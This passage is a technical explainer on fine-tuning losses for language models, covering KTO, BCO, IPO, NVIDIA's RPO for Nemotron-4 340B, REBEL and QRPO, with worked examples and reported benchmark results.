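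One of the human-aware methods was a simplified, offline version of PPO. It trained on stored responses instead of sampling new ones, and it replaced the reward model with fixed rewards of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. This result suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough with the right loss function, and KTO was the team's attempt to find a better loss.

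### The KTO loss

KTO starts from the log-ratio of a single response, log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], and subtracts a reference point z₀. For the curve it uses the logistic function σ, because Tversky and Kahneman's original formula is numerically unstable in training. The loss depends on the label:

desirable response: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − z₀) ) ]

undesirable response: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β · (z₀ − log-ratio) ) ]

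Training lowers the loss on a desirable response by raising its log-ratio above z₀, and on an undesirable response by lowering its log-ratio below z₀. The weights λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, control how much each kind of example counts. When one label is rarer, KTO's developers recommend choosing the weights so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable ones. With ten thumbs-down for every thumbs-up and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

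In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, or the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. If the policy crudely raises the probability of desirable responses by moving far from the reference, it also raises z₀, so it gains little. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn exactly what makes a response desirable.

Measuring the divergence would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch. In a batch of three, it computes the log-ratio of response 2 given prompt 1, of response 3 given prompt 2, and of response 1 given prompt 3. The estimate of z₀ is the average of these log-ratios, or zero if the average is negative. If they are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.4, z₀ is 0.3 for all three examples. KTO doesn't use the correctly matched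 responses for this estimate because people often selected them for being unusually good or bad, which makes their log-ratios atypically large. z₀ shifts the point from which KTO measures gains and losses, but gradients don't flow through it, so training doesn't directly minimize it.

### Why z₀ is not an estimate of log Z(x)

KTO's z₀ differs from log Z(x), the term that stops DPO from using a lone response. In the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, a response's log-ratio is its reward divided by β, minus log Z(x). Recovering the reward therefore requires adding log Z(x) to the log-ratio, whereas KTO subtracts z₀ from it. For the four programs at β = 0.1, log Z(x) is 8.93 throughout training, because it depends only on the rewards and the reference policy. In contrast, z₀ is zero at the start, when the trained and reference policies are identical, and is calculated without using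 the rewards.

Even the exact KL divergence doesn't match. At the optimal policy it equals

average reward of the policy's responses / β − log Z(x)

which is 9.72 − 8.93 = 0.79 in the example. Subtracting this quantity from a log-ratio does cancel Z(x), and leaves the response's reward minus the policy's average reward, divided by β. But that only works with the exact divergence for the same prompt. The estimate used in training pools mismatched text from several prompts into one number.

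In the exact solution, program A's target probability depends on how good the other programs are. But at the start of training, KTO makes the same update to A for a thumbs-up however good the others are, because its data don't contain that information.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that, if z₀ stays fixed, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes the values that KTO's curve assigns to them, although the optimal policy and the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. They see this as a possible strength, since it means that fitting preferences well doesn't guarantee high utility for the people who expressed them. Under DPO's derivation, however, KTO depends on an offset that shouldn't matter.

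### The four programs with a threshold

KTO's authors suggest that developers with numerical scores choose a threshold and call everything above it desirable. With a threshold of 0.5, programs A and B (scores of 1.0 and 0.9) become desirable and C and D (0.4 and 0) undesirable. At the start every log-ratio and z₀ are zero, so σ is at its midpoint and every response has a gradient weight of one quarter:

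| Feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, threshold 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| KTO, strict check, λ_D = 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

As in the earlier table of rankings, β multiplies all the weights.

The threshold discards all score differences within a group, so KTO promotes A and B equally and demotes C and D equally. B could fail three more tests without affecting training, but if C passed two more, its label would flip and KTO would promote it as strongly as A. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A 73% and B 27%, but the labels give no reason to favor A over B. The KTO paper also suggests giving extreme scores more weight, which would push D down harder than C. It leaves losses built on the scores themselves to future work.

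Labels can, however, show whether a response is good enough on its own, which pairs can't. The pair "C over D" makes DPO raise C relative to D, even though C fails six of its ten tests. With labels based on the threshold, KTO pushes both down. Because pairs lack this information, converting them into labels can mislabel responses. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Applied to "A over B", it would mark B undesirable even though B passes nine of its ten tests.

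### The 2024 experiments

The first comparison used the same seven models as the test of human-aware losses. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while those trained with KTO alone kept their responses at about the usual length.

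The most cited numbers come from a second experiment, in which the team trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a chat model based on Mistral-7B, for one pass over UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by AI. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
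| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without z₀ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |

KTO still led DPO by 10 points on GSM8K when trained on only one response per prompt, which halves the data and removes the pairing. The reference point accounted for 4 of KTO's 13.5 points of advantage, so even a crude baseline helps here, but most of the gain comes from something else. That appears to be the shape of the curve, since using log σ, as DPO does, removed 11 points (last row). However, KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

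To test KTO on unbalanced data, the team discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. At the 90% limit, one desirable example remained for every ten undesirable ones. With λ_D set to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. This is a fairly weak test, because in the earlier comparison on the same kind of data, preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters virtually no improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

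The final experiment used Mistral-7B, trained on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations. GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the dataset's own response 60.0% of the time and KTO's 65.2%. With only one response per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%, KTO's figure was 63.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so GPT-4's judgments don't show a clear difference between the methods. The human judgments do. In 214 comparisons for each model, people preferred KTO's output to the dataset's response 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

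These comparisons used DPO's default learning rate for every method. The team later found that KTO works best at a rate 2 to 10 times higher, so the shared setting probably didn't favor KTO.

### Noisy labels and hard examples

KTO was meant to make up for weaker labels by using more of them. Having more labels can't explain why KTO sometimes beat DPO on the same data, but Ethayarajh and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons.

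One is that KTO ignores extreme examples. The gradient of its loss for one response has the weight

λ · β · σ(t) · (1 − σ(t)), where t = β · (log-ratio − z₀)

The product σ(t)(1 − σ(t)) is 0.25 at t = 0 and falls to 0.007 at t = ±5. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution vanishes as t goes to ±∞, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. DPO's weight vanishes only for pairs in which the preferred response already has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

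KTO largely ignores a thumbs-up response with a very low log-ratio. This protects the model from noise if the user clicked the wrong button, but the response may instead be correct and hard to learn. A model that almost never produces a certain kind of proof needs examples of that kind most, and KTO could learn little from them if training has already driven their log-ratios far down. "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" acknowledges this risk of underfitting and suggests a lower β and more passes over the data.

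The other reason is that DPO and KTO respond differently when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a formal answer to a casual one and 40% prefer the reverse. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of a formal answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1. If the reference policy was 100 times as likely to give the casual answer, the trained policy would still give the casual answer more often. With equal weights for both labels, a KTO update always increases the probability of the formal answer relative to the casual one.

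The theorem is correct, but it compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update. Starting from the reference policy, DPO's first update also favors the majority. DPO stops short because its KL-penalized objective balances a 60-40 split in preferences against a reference policy that strongly favors the minority's choice. In the theorem's setting, KTO never reaches such a balance and keeps moving toward the majority's choice, however narrow the majority. The authors concede that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

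### What KTO gives up, and how it did later

DPO's main theoretical attraction is that, under its assumptions, it has the same optimal policy as RLHF. KTO has no such guarantee. In DPO, β comes from the objective, where it sets the strength of the KL penalty. In KTO, β is introduced separately and controls how quickly the value function flattens, which the KTO paper interprets as risk aversion. According to the paper, β has a similar effect in practice on how far the policy moves. But the KL divergence enters KTO only as a reference point through which no gradient flows, so one can't interpret the trained policy as the exact solution for some reward.

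A missing guarantee would matter less if KTO reliably won in practice, and later results are mixed. In their survey of DPO variants, Liu and colleagues trained four models and averaged six benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 |

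KTO did better than DPO on the two base models, which first went through supervised fine-tuning. On the two instruct models, it did slightly worse, and both methods lowered the average. Jung and colleagues compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to judge win rates. On two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally fell short of DPO.

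Ethayarajh and colleagues had anticipated such results, arguing that no human-aware loss is best in every setting. They recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if one label is much rarer than the other. For clean and consistent preference pairs, they expect DPO to work better because KTO may underfit. They think KTO does well on public preference data because those data are noisy and contradictory.

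### Binary classifier optimization

Jung and colleagues keep the single labels but move back toward DPO. Their method, binary classifier optimization (BCO), treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that has to tell thumbs-up from thumbs-down. The usual loss for such a classifier, binary cross-entropy, is −log σ(a) for a desirable response with implicit reward a and −log σ(−b) for an undesirable one with implicit reward b. If both answer the same prompt, the sum is

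log(1 + e^(−a) + e^b + e^(b−a))

The DPO loss for the same pair is log(1 + e^(b−a)). Cross-entropy is always larger, so reducing it limits how high the DPO loss can be. The two extra terms in the cross-entropy, e^(−a) and e^b, make this bound loose. Subtracting a constant δ from both implicit rewards, a and b, keeps the bound valid, and the sum of the extra terms is smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. BCO sets δ halfway between the average implicit rewards of all thumbs-up and all thumbs-down examples, and smooths it over time.

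BCO's δ, like KTO's z₀, is a single number shared across prompts. The bound applies to pairs of responses to the same prompt. Click logs contain few such pairs, so the bound gives less assurance for unpaired data than it seems to. Minimizing an upper bound also doesn't necessarily lead to DPO's solution.

In practice, BCO differs from KTO mainly in how it weights hard examples. For a desirable response with an implicit reward 5 below the reference point, BCO's gradient weight is 0.993, compared with KTO's 0.007 (leaving out β). Jung and colleagues also criticize KTO for never letting z₀ fall below zero. They argue that the average implicit reward has to fall during training for the policy to move away from the reference model, and that keeping the reference point at zero or above hinders this.

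In their experiments, BCO performed about as well as DPO on the two preference datasets. They also tested the methods on HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated two responses per prompt for helpfulness on a five-point scale. For DPO, they used the higher-scoring response as the chosen one and dropped ties. For BCO and KTO, they counted a score of 4 as a thumbs-up and 3 or lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO beat it only on the small ones. A threshold can thus preserve more of the useful information in ratings than pairs do, perhaps because it doesn't treat the better of two bad answers as good.

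These results are hard to reconcile with the KTO experiments, where replacing σ with log σ, which gives a loss close to BCO's, removed nearly all of KTO's lead on GSM8K. The two papers used different reference points and models, and the KTO experiments measured math accuracy while Jung and colleagues measured a judge's preferences. Jung and colleagues also varied only the number of passes over the data between experiments, which may have hurt KTO if it needs a higher learning rate. Neither paper settles whether σ or log σ is better for binary labels.

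### One loss for pairs, labels and scores

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, start from the DPO loss itself and show that part of it never needed pairs. (They abbreviate the method as PRO, but it has no connection to preference ranking optimization.) The idea is easiest to see for one pair. If d is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, then

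−log σ(d) = −d/2 + KL( ½ ‖ σ(d) ) + log 2

where the KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(d). The first part, −d/2, contains all the information about who won. It splits into a separate term for each response, one pushing the chosen response up and one pushing the rejected response down. The KL term is the same whichever response won. It is zero when d is zero and grows as the two implicit rewards move apart, so it acts as a brake.

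Averaged over many comparisons, the first part scores each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn response, minus one half. Guo and colleagues point out that this score can also come from other kinds of feedback. A thumbs-up can count as +½ and a thumbs-down as −½, and a numerical reward can be used directly, in each case after subtracting the average. The scores for the four programs are as follows.

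| Feedback | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairwise comparisons | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Binary labels, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Test scores | 0.425 | 0.325 | −0.175 | −0.575 |

The top row has the same proportions as the first DPO update on all six pairs. Only the bottom row reflects the small gap between A and B and the larger one between B and C.

The split also helps explain likelihood displacement. Ordinary DPO applies the brake only between the two responses in a pair, so both can lose probability. Since the brake doesn't depend on labels, one could apply it to every possible response, and Guo and colleagues prove that this would determine each labeled response's probability. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so they group all the unlabeled ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total probability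 of the labeled ones. This adds almost no computation to training.

The hyper response also gives a single labeled response something to be compared with. An optimum exists only if the developer makes the brake strong enough. At that optimum, a labeled response has a higher ratio of new to old probability than the unlabeled text if its score is positive, and a lower ratio if its score is negative. The target is finite and depends on the size of the score, so the method can use magnitudes that KTO's threshold discards.

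Logs with one response per prompt are still hard to use, because the derivation subtracts each prompt's average score, which would leave zero for a single response. The average then has to come from other prompts, which may be easier or harder. KTO has the same difficulty with z₀.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the method performed as well as or better than DPO and several methods designed for one type of feedback. Its results with one desirable example for every hundred undesirable ones were comparable to those with balanced labels.

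### Newer uses of unpaired labels

Researchers have since applied KTO to models for which DPO is awkward for other reasons. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right, so nobody can compute the exact probability of a response. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced each log-probability in KTO with an estimated lower bound. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct this way and used an automatic judge to compare it with the original model. The trained model's adjusted win rates were 65.9% on one dataset and 62.3% on another. These results don't show how KTO compares with training on preference pairs.

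Jindal and colleagues also dropped the mismatched prompts and used the average log-ratio of the batch as the reference point, so their z₀ no longer estimates the KL divergence. They prove that, among constants shared by a batch, this one adds the least estimation noise to the centered log-ratios. When they varied the mix of labels, extra desirable examples helped more than extra undesirable ones, which fits the weights that the KTO paper recommends.

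Negative labels can also be inferred without anyone having disapproved of a response. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user by treating that user's data as positive and other users' data as implicitly negative. A plain binary loss would then penalize whatever the users have in common, including the ability to do the task, so the paper uses an objective from positive-unlabeled learning, which treats the other users' data as a mixture of good and bad examples.

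Evidence from real clicks is still scarce. In the comparisons of DPO with KTO and BCO described here, the binary labels came from preference pairs or annotators' ratings, so every method had access to the same responses. A company with a large log of clicks and few pairs is in a different situation, and the KTO team's original argument, that more data could make up for weaker labels, applies most directly there.

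## Scores for two responses in Nemotron-4 340B and REBEL

A reward model or test suite provides more information than a click because it scores every response. To use DPO, a developer marks the higher-scoring of two responses as chosen and discards the scores.

### Why DPO sets no target for the gap

Let d be the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For the four programs, d should equal the difference in score, which is 0.1 for A over B and 1.0 for A over D (log-ratio differences of 1 and 10 at β = 0.1). The DPO loss, −log σ(d), keeps falling as d grows past either value, from 0.31 at d = 1 to 0.007 at d = 5.

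Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If one response always wins, only an infinite difference in reward fits the data. The optimal policy then gives the other response a probability of zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty has the least effect where the labels are most one-sided. Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will all pick it about half the time, and a single annotator's label always looks unanimous. They argue that RLHF is less affected because regularization keeps the reward model's scores finite.

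In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each response, with training pairs that share no responses. Every minimum of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap for every pair. A larger β can slow the gap's growth but doesn't change its limit. At some of these minima, even the chosen responses have almost no probability, because the loss only requires the rejected ones to have far less.

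NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a milder version of this problem in a large model. During DPO training, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell as the gap between them grew, even when the chosen responses were good. After long training, when one benchmark score improved, another usually declined.

### The fixed target of IPO

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as a remedy, changes the reward in the KL-penalized objective. The new reward is the probability that a response beats another one drawn from a fixed policy, such as the policy that produced the dataset. It can't exceed 1, so the optimal policy never needs an infinite gap. The loss for a pair, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes it, is equivalent to

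[ log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β) ]²

The factor of one half comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target is 1/β for a win and zero for a loss, so the best single value for the difference is halfway between them, at 1/(2β).

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 for every pair, which is five times what it should be for A over B and half what it should be for A over D. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a constant margin may also be too small to correct the reference policy's order. A difference of 5 multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen response by about 148. If the reference policy makes the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one, the rejected response is still about 7 times as probable when the IPO loss reaches zero.

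With all six pairs of programs, the differences can't all be 5, because the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. The best compromise puts neighbors 2.5 apart and A and D 7.5 apart. IPO's objective gives the same spacing. Against a random draw from the four programs, counting a tie as half a win, A wins 87.5% of the time and B wins 62.5%, and dividing the difference of 0.25 by β gives 2.5. The test scores affect the result only by determining which program wins each comparison.

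IPO's targets also depend on the other responses in the comparison. If a developer added four more programs, all worse than B, the target for A over B would fall from 2.5 to 1.25. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for IPO's optimal policy that separates the effect of the sampling policy from that of the reference policy.

### Soft labels and reward-aware preference optimization

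A developer who has the scores can give each pair a probability instead of a hard label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of s implies that the better response wins with probability p = σ(s), which is 0.525 for A over B and 0.731 for A over D. Soft-label DPO uses this probability to mix the losses for the two possible outcomes:

−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. It is zero only when d = s, so the minimum is at the correct gap for every pair. If the gap grows past its target, the slope becomes positive and training narrows the gap again.

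The scores also change the first update. At d = 0, the slope is −0.025 for A over B and −0.231 for A over D, so the second pair is weighted about nine times as heavily as the first. With hard labels, both slopes are −0.5.

NVIDIA used a loss of this kind, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), to train Nemotron-4 340B. Its engineers had noticed that some rejected responses were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, and that DPO made the model unlearn these good responses unnecessarily. With b = η · s, where η is a constant that sets the scale of the scores, the RPO loss is

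σ(b) · log[ σ(b) / σ(d) ] + (1 − σ(b)) · log[ (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(d)) ]

This loss is the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, one set by the scores and the other by the policy. It equals the soft-label loss minus a term that depends only on the scores, so the two losses have the same gradient when η = 1, the value NVIDIA used.

RPO was the last stage in the alignment of Nemotron-4 340B. After pretraining, NVIDIA applied supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 coding examples and then on 200,000 general ones. It then ran one pass of DPO over 160,000 preference pairs, with an added supervised loss on the chosen responses to limit the fall in their probabilities. Finally, it ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, and each round used the model from the previous one as both its starting point and its reference policy. NVIDIA's reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had ranked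 most of the pairs.

| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (math) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

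The first round of RPO improved every benchmark, and IFEval rose by 16.5 points. Later rounds added less, and two scores dipped along the way. These results don't show that the new loss caused the gains, because RPO also used nearly twice as many pairs as DPO, filtered the chosen responses less strictly, and started from a model that had already gone through DPO. A fair test would have run a second round of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, but NVIDIA doesn't report one.

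### REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, reach the same targets with a squared error. They start from DPO's equation for the reward and train the policy to minimize the squared difference between its two sides. To remove the unknown Z(x), they first subtract the equation for a second response, as DPO does, which leaves the loss

[ β · (log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂) − (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ]²

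Swapping y₁ and y₂ doesn't change the loss, so no one has to label one response as preferred. The loss is zero when the log-ratios differ by the score gap divided by β.

| Loss, at β = 0.1 | Target for A over B | Target for C over D | Target for A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | none |
| Soft label fixed at 90% | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| IPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Soft label from the scores, RPO with η = 1, REBEL | 1 | 4 | 10 |

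Each pair has its own target, a difference between log-ratios. A fixed soft label, which developers use to allow for wrong labels, makes that difference finite but does not depend on the scores.

RPO and REBEL have the same target but differ in how strongly they correct errors. Close to the target, the RPO loss is approximately one eighth of the squared error in d, so the two methods behave alike. Far from it, the slope of the RPO loss can't exceed 1, while the slope of the squared error grows with the distance. For reward gaps of 8 and 10, RPO's soft labels are 0.9997 and 0.99995, so it hardly distinguishes the two gaps. REBEL does distinguish them, but pairs with very large gaps can dominate its updates.

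REBEL is also an online method. In each round, the current policy generates at least one response in every pair, usually both, and the log-ratios compare the new policy with the policy at the start of that round. If every round solved its regression exactly, the log-ratios of A and D relative to the original model would differ by 30 after three rounds at β = 0.1. One round at β = 0.033 would produce the same difference. Updating the reference policy therefore loosens the limit on the total change in both REBEL and NVIDIA's three rounds of RPO.

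Gao and colleagues prove that if each regression predicts score differences well on new samples of the same kind, one of the resulting policies performs nearly as well as the best policy that the sampled responses cover. If the sampling policy almost never produces a certain kind of response, the guarantee is weak for any policy that relies on such responses.

Fisch and colleagues apply the same squared loss to stored responses and call it distilled DPO. They show that if the reward is known and the pairs cover every possible response, minimizing this loss gives exactly the optimal policy. For the four programs, three pairs are enough (A with B, B with C, and C with D). The score gaps in these pairs determine the log-ratio differences between neighboring programs, and because the probabilities must sum to 100%, only the optimal policy matches them.

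### Results for REBEL

The main experiment trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written ones. Iterative DPO ran the same training loop as REBEL but reduced each score difference to a binary label and used the DPO loss. The numbers are win rates in percent.

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
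| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

REBEL beat iterative DPO by 8 and 7 points, and this comparison comes closest to isolating the value of the score gap. REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model. For the smallest models, its KL divergence was 32.6, compared with 29.7 for iterative DPO. REBEL's lead over PPO nearly disappeared at the largest size, where Gao and colleagues took the PPO figure from another team's paper. REBEL needs about as much time and memory as iterative DPO and less than PPO, which trains a second network to estimate values.

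A second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. DPO and the first round of REBEL trained on the same pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, REBEL won 48.3% of comparisons after a correction for length, DPO won 44.9%, and the original model won 22.9%. Without the correction, REBEL led DPO by only 41.8% to 41.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it led by 34.5 to 34.0. Further rounds of REBEL raised the AlpacaEval score a little and lowered the Arena-Hard score to about 30, which the team attributes to overfitting.

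Always pairing the best response with the worst may partly explain why the advantage was so much smaller. This removes the near-ties, where a hard label is most misleading.

### NVIDIA's later comparison

NVIDIA researchers returned to the subject with a more controlled experiment. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats many methods as versions of RPO that differ in their targets and measures of distance. DPO is the version with an infinite target gap, and IPO uses a squared error and a constant target.

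Nemotron-4-340B-Reward stood in for the human judge. It scored both the training responses and the outputs of the trained models, so the feedback matched the goal. The models were Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. The training data paired the highest-scoring response to each of 120,000 prompts with a randomly chosen one. The table gives win rates in percent against the supervised fine-tuned model on held-out prompts of the same kind.

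| Training | Responses per prompt | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 2 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| RPO, offline | 2 | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared error, offline | 2 | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| RPO, offline | 4 | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| RPO, online | 4 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared error, online | 4 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| RPO, online, with a learned reward model | 4 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

RPO did no better than DPO offline, even though the same judge supplied RPO's scores and evaluated the models. The squared error, which is the offline form of REBEL's loss for two responses, did clearly worse. On a second set of prompts, RPO was slightly ahead of DPO for the small model and slightly behind for the large one. Using four responses instead of two made little difference.

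These results are evidence against the idea that DPO's main weakness is the missing score gap, but they don't refute the theory. Sun and colleagues tuned each method and selected its best checkpoint on separate prompts, so they could stop DPO before its gaps grew too large. The win rates also don't measure how far a model has moved from its reference policy, which is one of the two terms in the KL-penalized objective. The results for the 70-billion-parameter models come from single runs.

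Sampling fresh responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and RPO. Sampling four per prompt raised RPO's win rate by more than 8 points at both model sizes. Three rounds of online RPO, with the reference policy updated after each, gave the large model a 93.8% win rate on the second set of prompts, compared with 85.5% after one round.

REBEL clearly outperformed iterative DPO, which is hard to reconcile with the poor offline results for the squared error. Different models and tasks may explain part of the discrepancy. REBEL also generates its own pairs and resets its reference policy each round, so its targets stay closer to what the current model can reach. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), which continues work on this question, claims provable gains from ratings.

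### Remaining limits

DPO relies only on the order of the scores, but a method that uses score gaps also relies on their scale. Suppose someone adds ten easy tests to the suite, and A, B and C pass them all while D fails them all. The scores change from 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0 to 1.0, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. The order is the same, so DPO's training data don't change. But the target for A over C falls from 6 to 3, while that for A over D stays at 10. No single value of β or η can correct for this, because the gaps no longer have the same proportions.

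Reward models raise the same issue. If a developer trains one on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, the difference s between two responses' scores estimates the log-odds that people would prefer the first, and σ(s) estimates how often they would. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward instead predicts ratings for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and takes their weighted sum. A gap of 1 on that scale may not correspond to a 73% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring response.

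The scores can also be wrong. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on its preferences, online RPO barely improved on supervised fine-tuning. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. Fisch and colleagues studied length bias by training on summaries in which length correlated with winning. Distilled DPO did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data, particularly in versions that guard against errors in the reward. One version trains five reward models on data with different length biases and optimizes for the worst case among them.

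A score gap, like a plain preference pair, doesn't show whether either response is good. Training pushes C and D as far apart as it would push two programs with scores of 1.0 and 0.6. Even with a finite target for the gap, both probabilities can fall together, as they can under DPO. NVIDIA kept a small supervised loss on the chosen responses during RPO.

And each of these losses still needs a second response to the same prompt, because a single score leaves no gap to fit.

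## Scores for single responses and quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO)

Even a single scored response has a target under DPO's equation for the reward. Its log-ratio should equal its reward minus β log Z(x), divided by β. Training can aim for this with a squared error on the single response:

[ r(x, y) − β log Z(x) − β · log-ratio of y ]²

β log Z(x) acts as a threshold for the reward. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so the first update raises the response's probability if its reward exceeds β log Z(x) and lowers it otherwise. Later updates move the log-ratio toward its target and stop once it gets there.

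The hard part is finding the threshold. Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), by Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that a short formula gives the threshold exactly.

### Why sampling fails to find the threshold

The figure of about 10^40 samples for estimating Z(x), from Matrenok and colleagues, follows from a formula for the noise in the estimate. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the number of samples n is large, the estimate of log Z(x) has a standard deviation of about

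√( (exp(σ²/β²) − 1) / n )

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e^100, or about 10^43, and n must be at least that large.

The number is so large because most of Z(x) comes from responses about 10 standard deviations above the mean, which occur roughly once in 10^23 samples. In a million samples, the best reward would typically be about 4.9. The estimate of β log Z(x) would then be about 3.5 instead of the true value of 5, which would make every target log-ratio for that prompt about 15 too high.

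Only the ratio of σ to β matters, so the problem is much milder when rewards vary less. With σ = 0.2 and β still at 0.1, about 5,000 samples bring the error in a log-ratio down to 0.1. That is feasible for one prompt, but a preference dataset can have 60,000 prompts, and each needs its own estimate of Z(x).

### A reward with a known distribution

Z(x) is a sum over all possible texts, but it depends only on how the rewards of reference responses are distributed. Responses with the same reward contribute in the same way, so one can group them by reward and add up the groups. If the reward distribution has a known mathematical form, a formula can replace the sampling.

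The distribution of real rewards has no standard form and changes from prompt to prompt. QRPO avoids this problem by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses to the same prompt whose reward is equal or lower. A response that scores at least as well as 80% of them gets a quantile of 0.8.

Quantiles have the same distribution for every prompt. By definition, a tenth of the reference responses fall in the lowest tenth, another tenth fall in the next, and so on, so the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. (This assumes that exact ties are rare.) The average of exp(quantile/β) is then a simple integral:

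Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

The formula no longer contains the prompt x, so Z is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the threshold β log Z is about 0.77.
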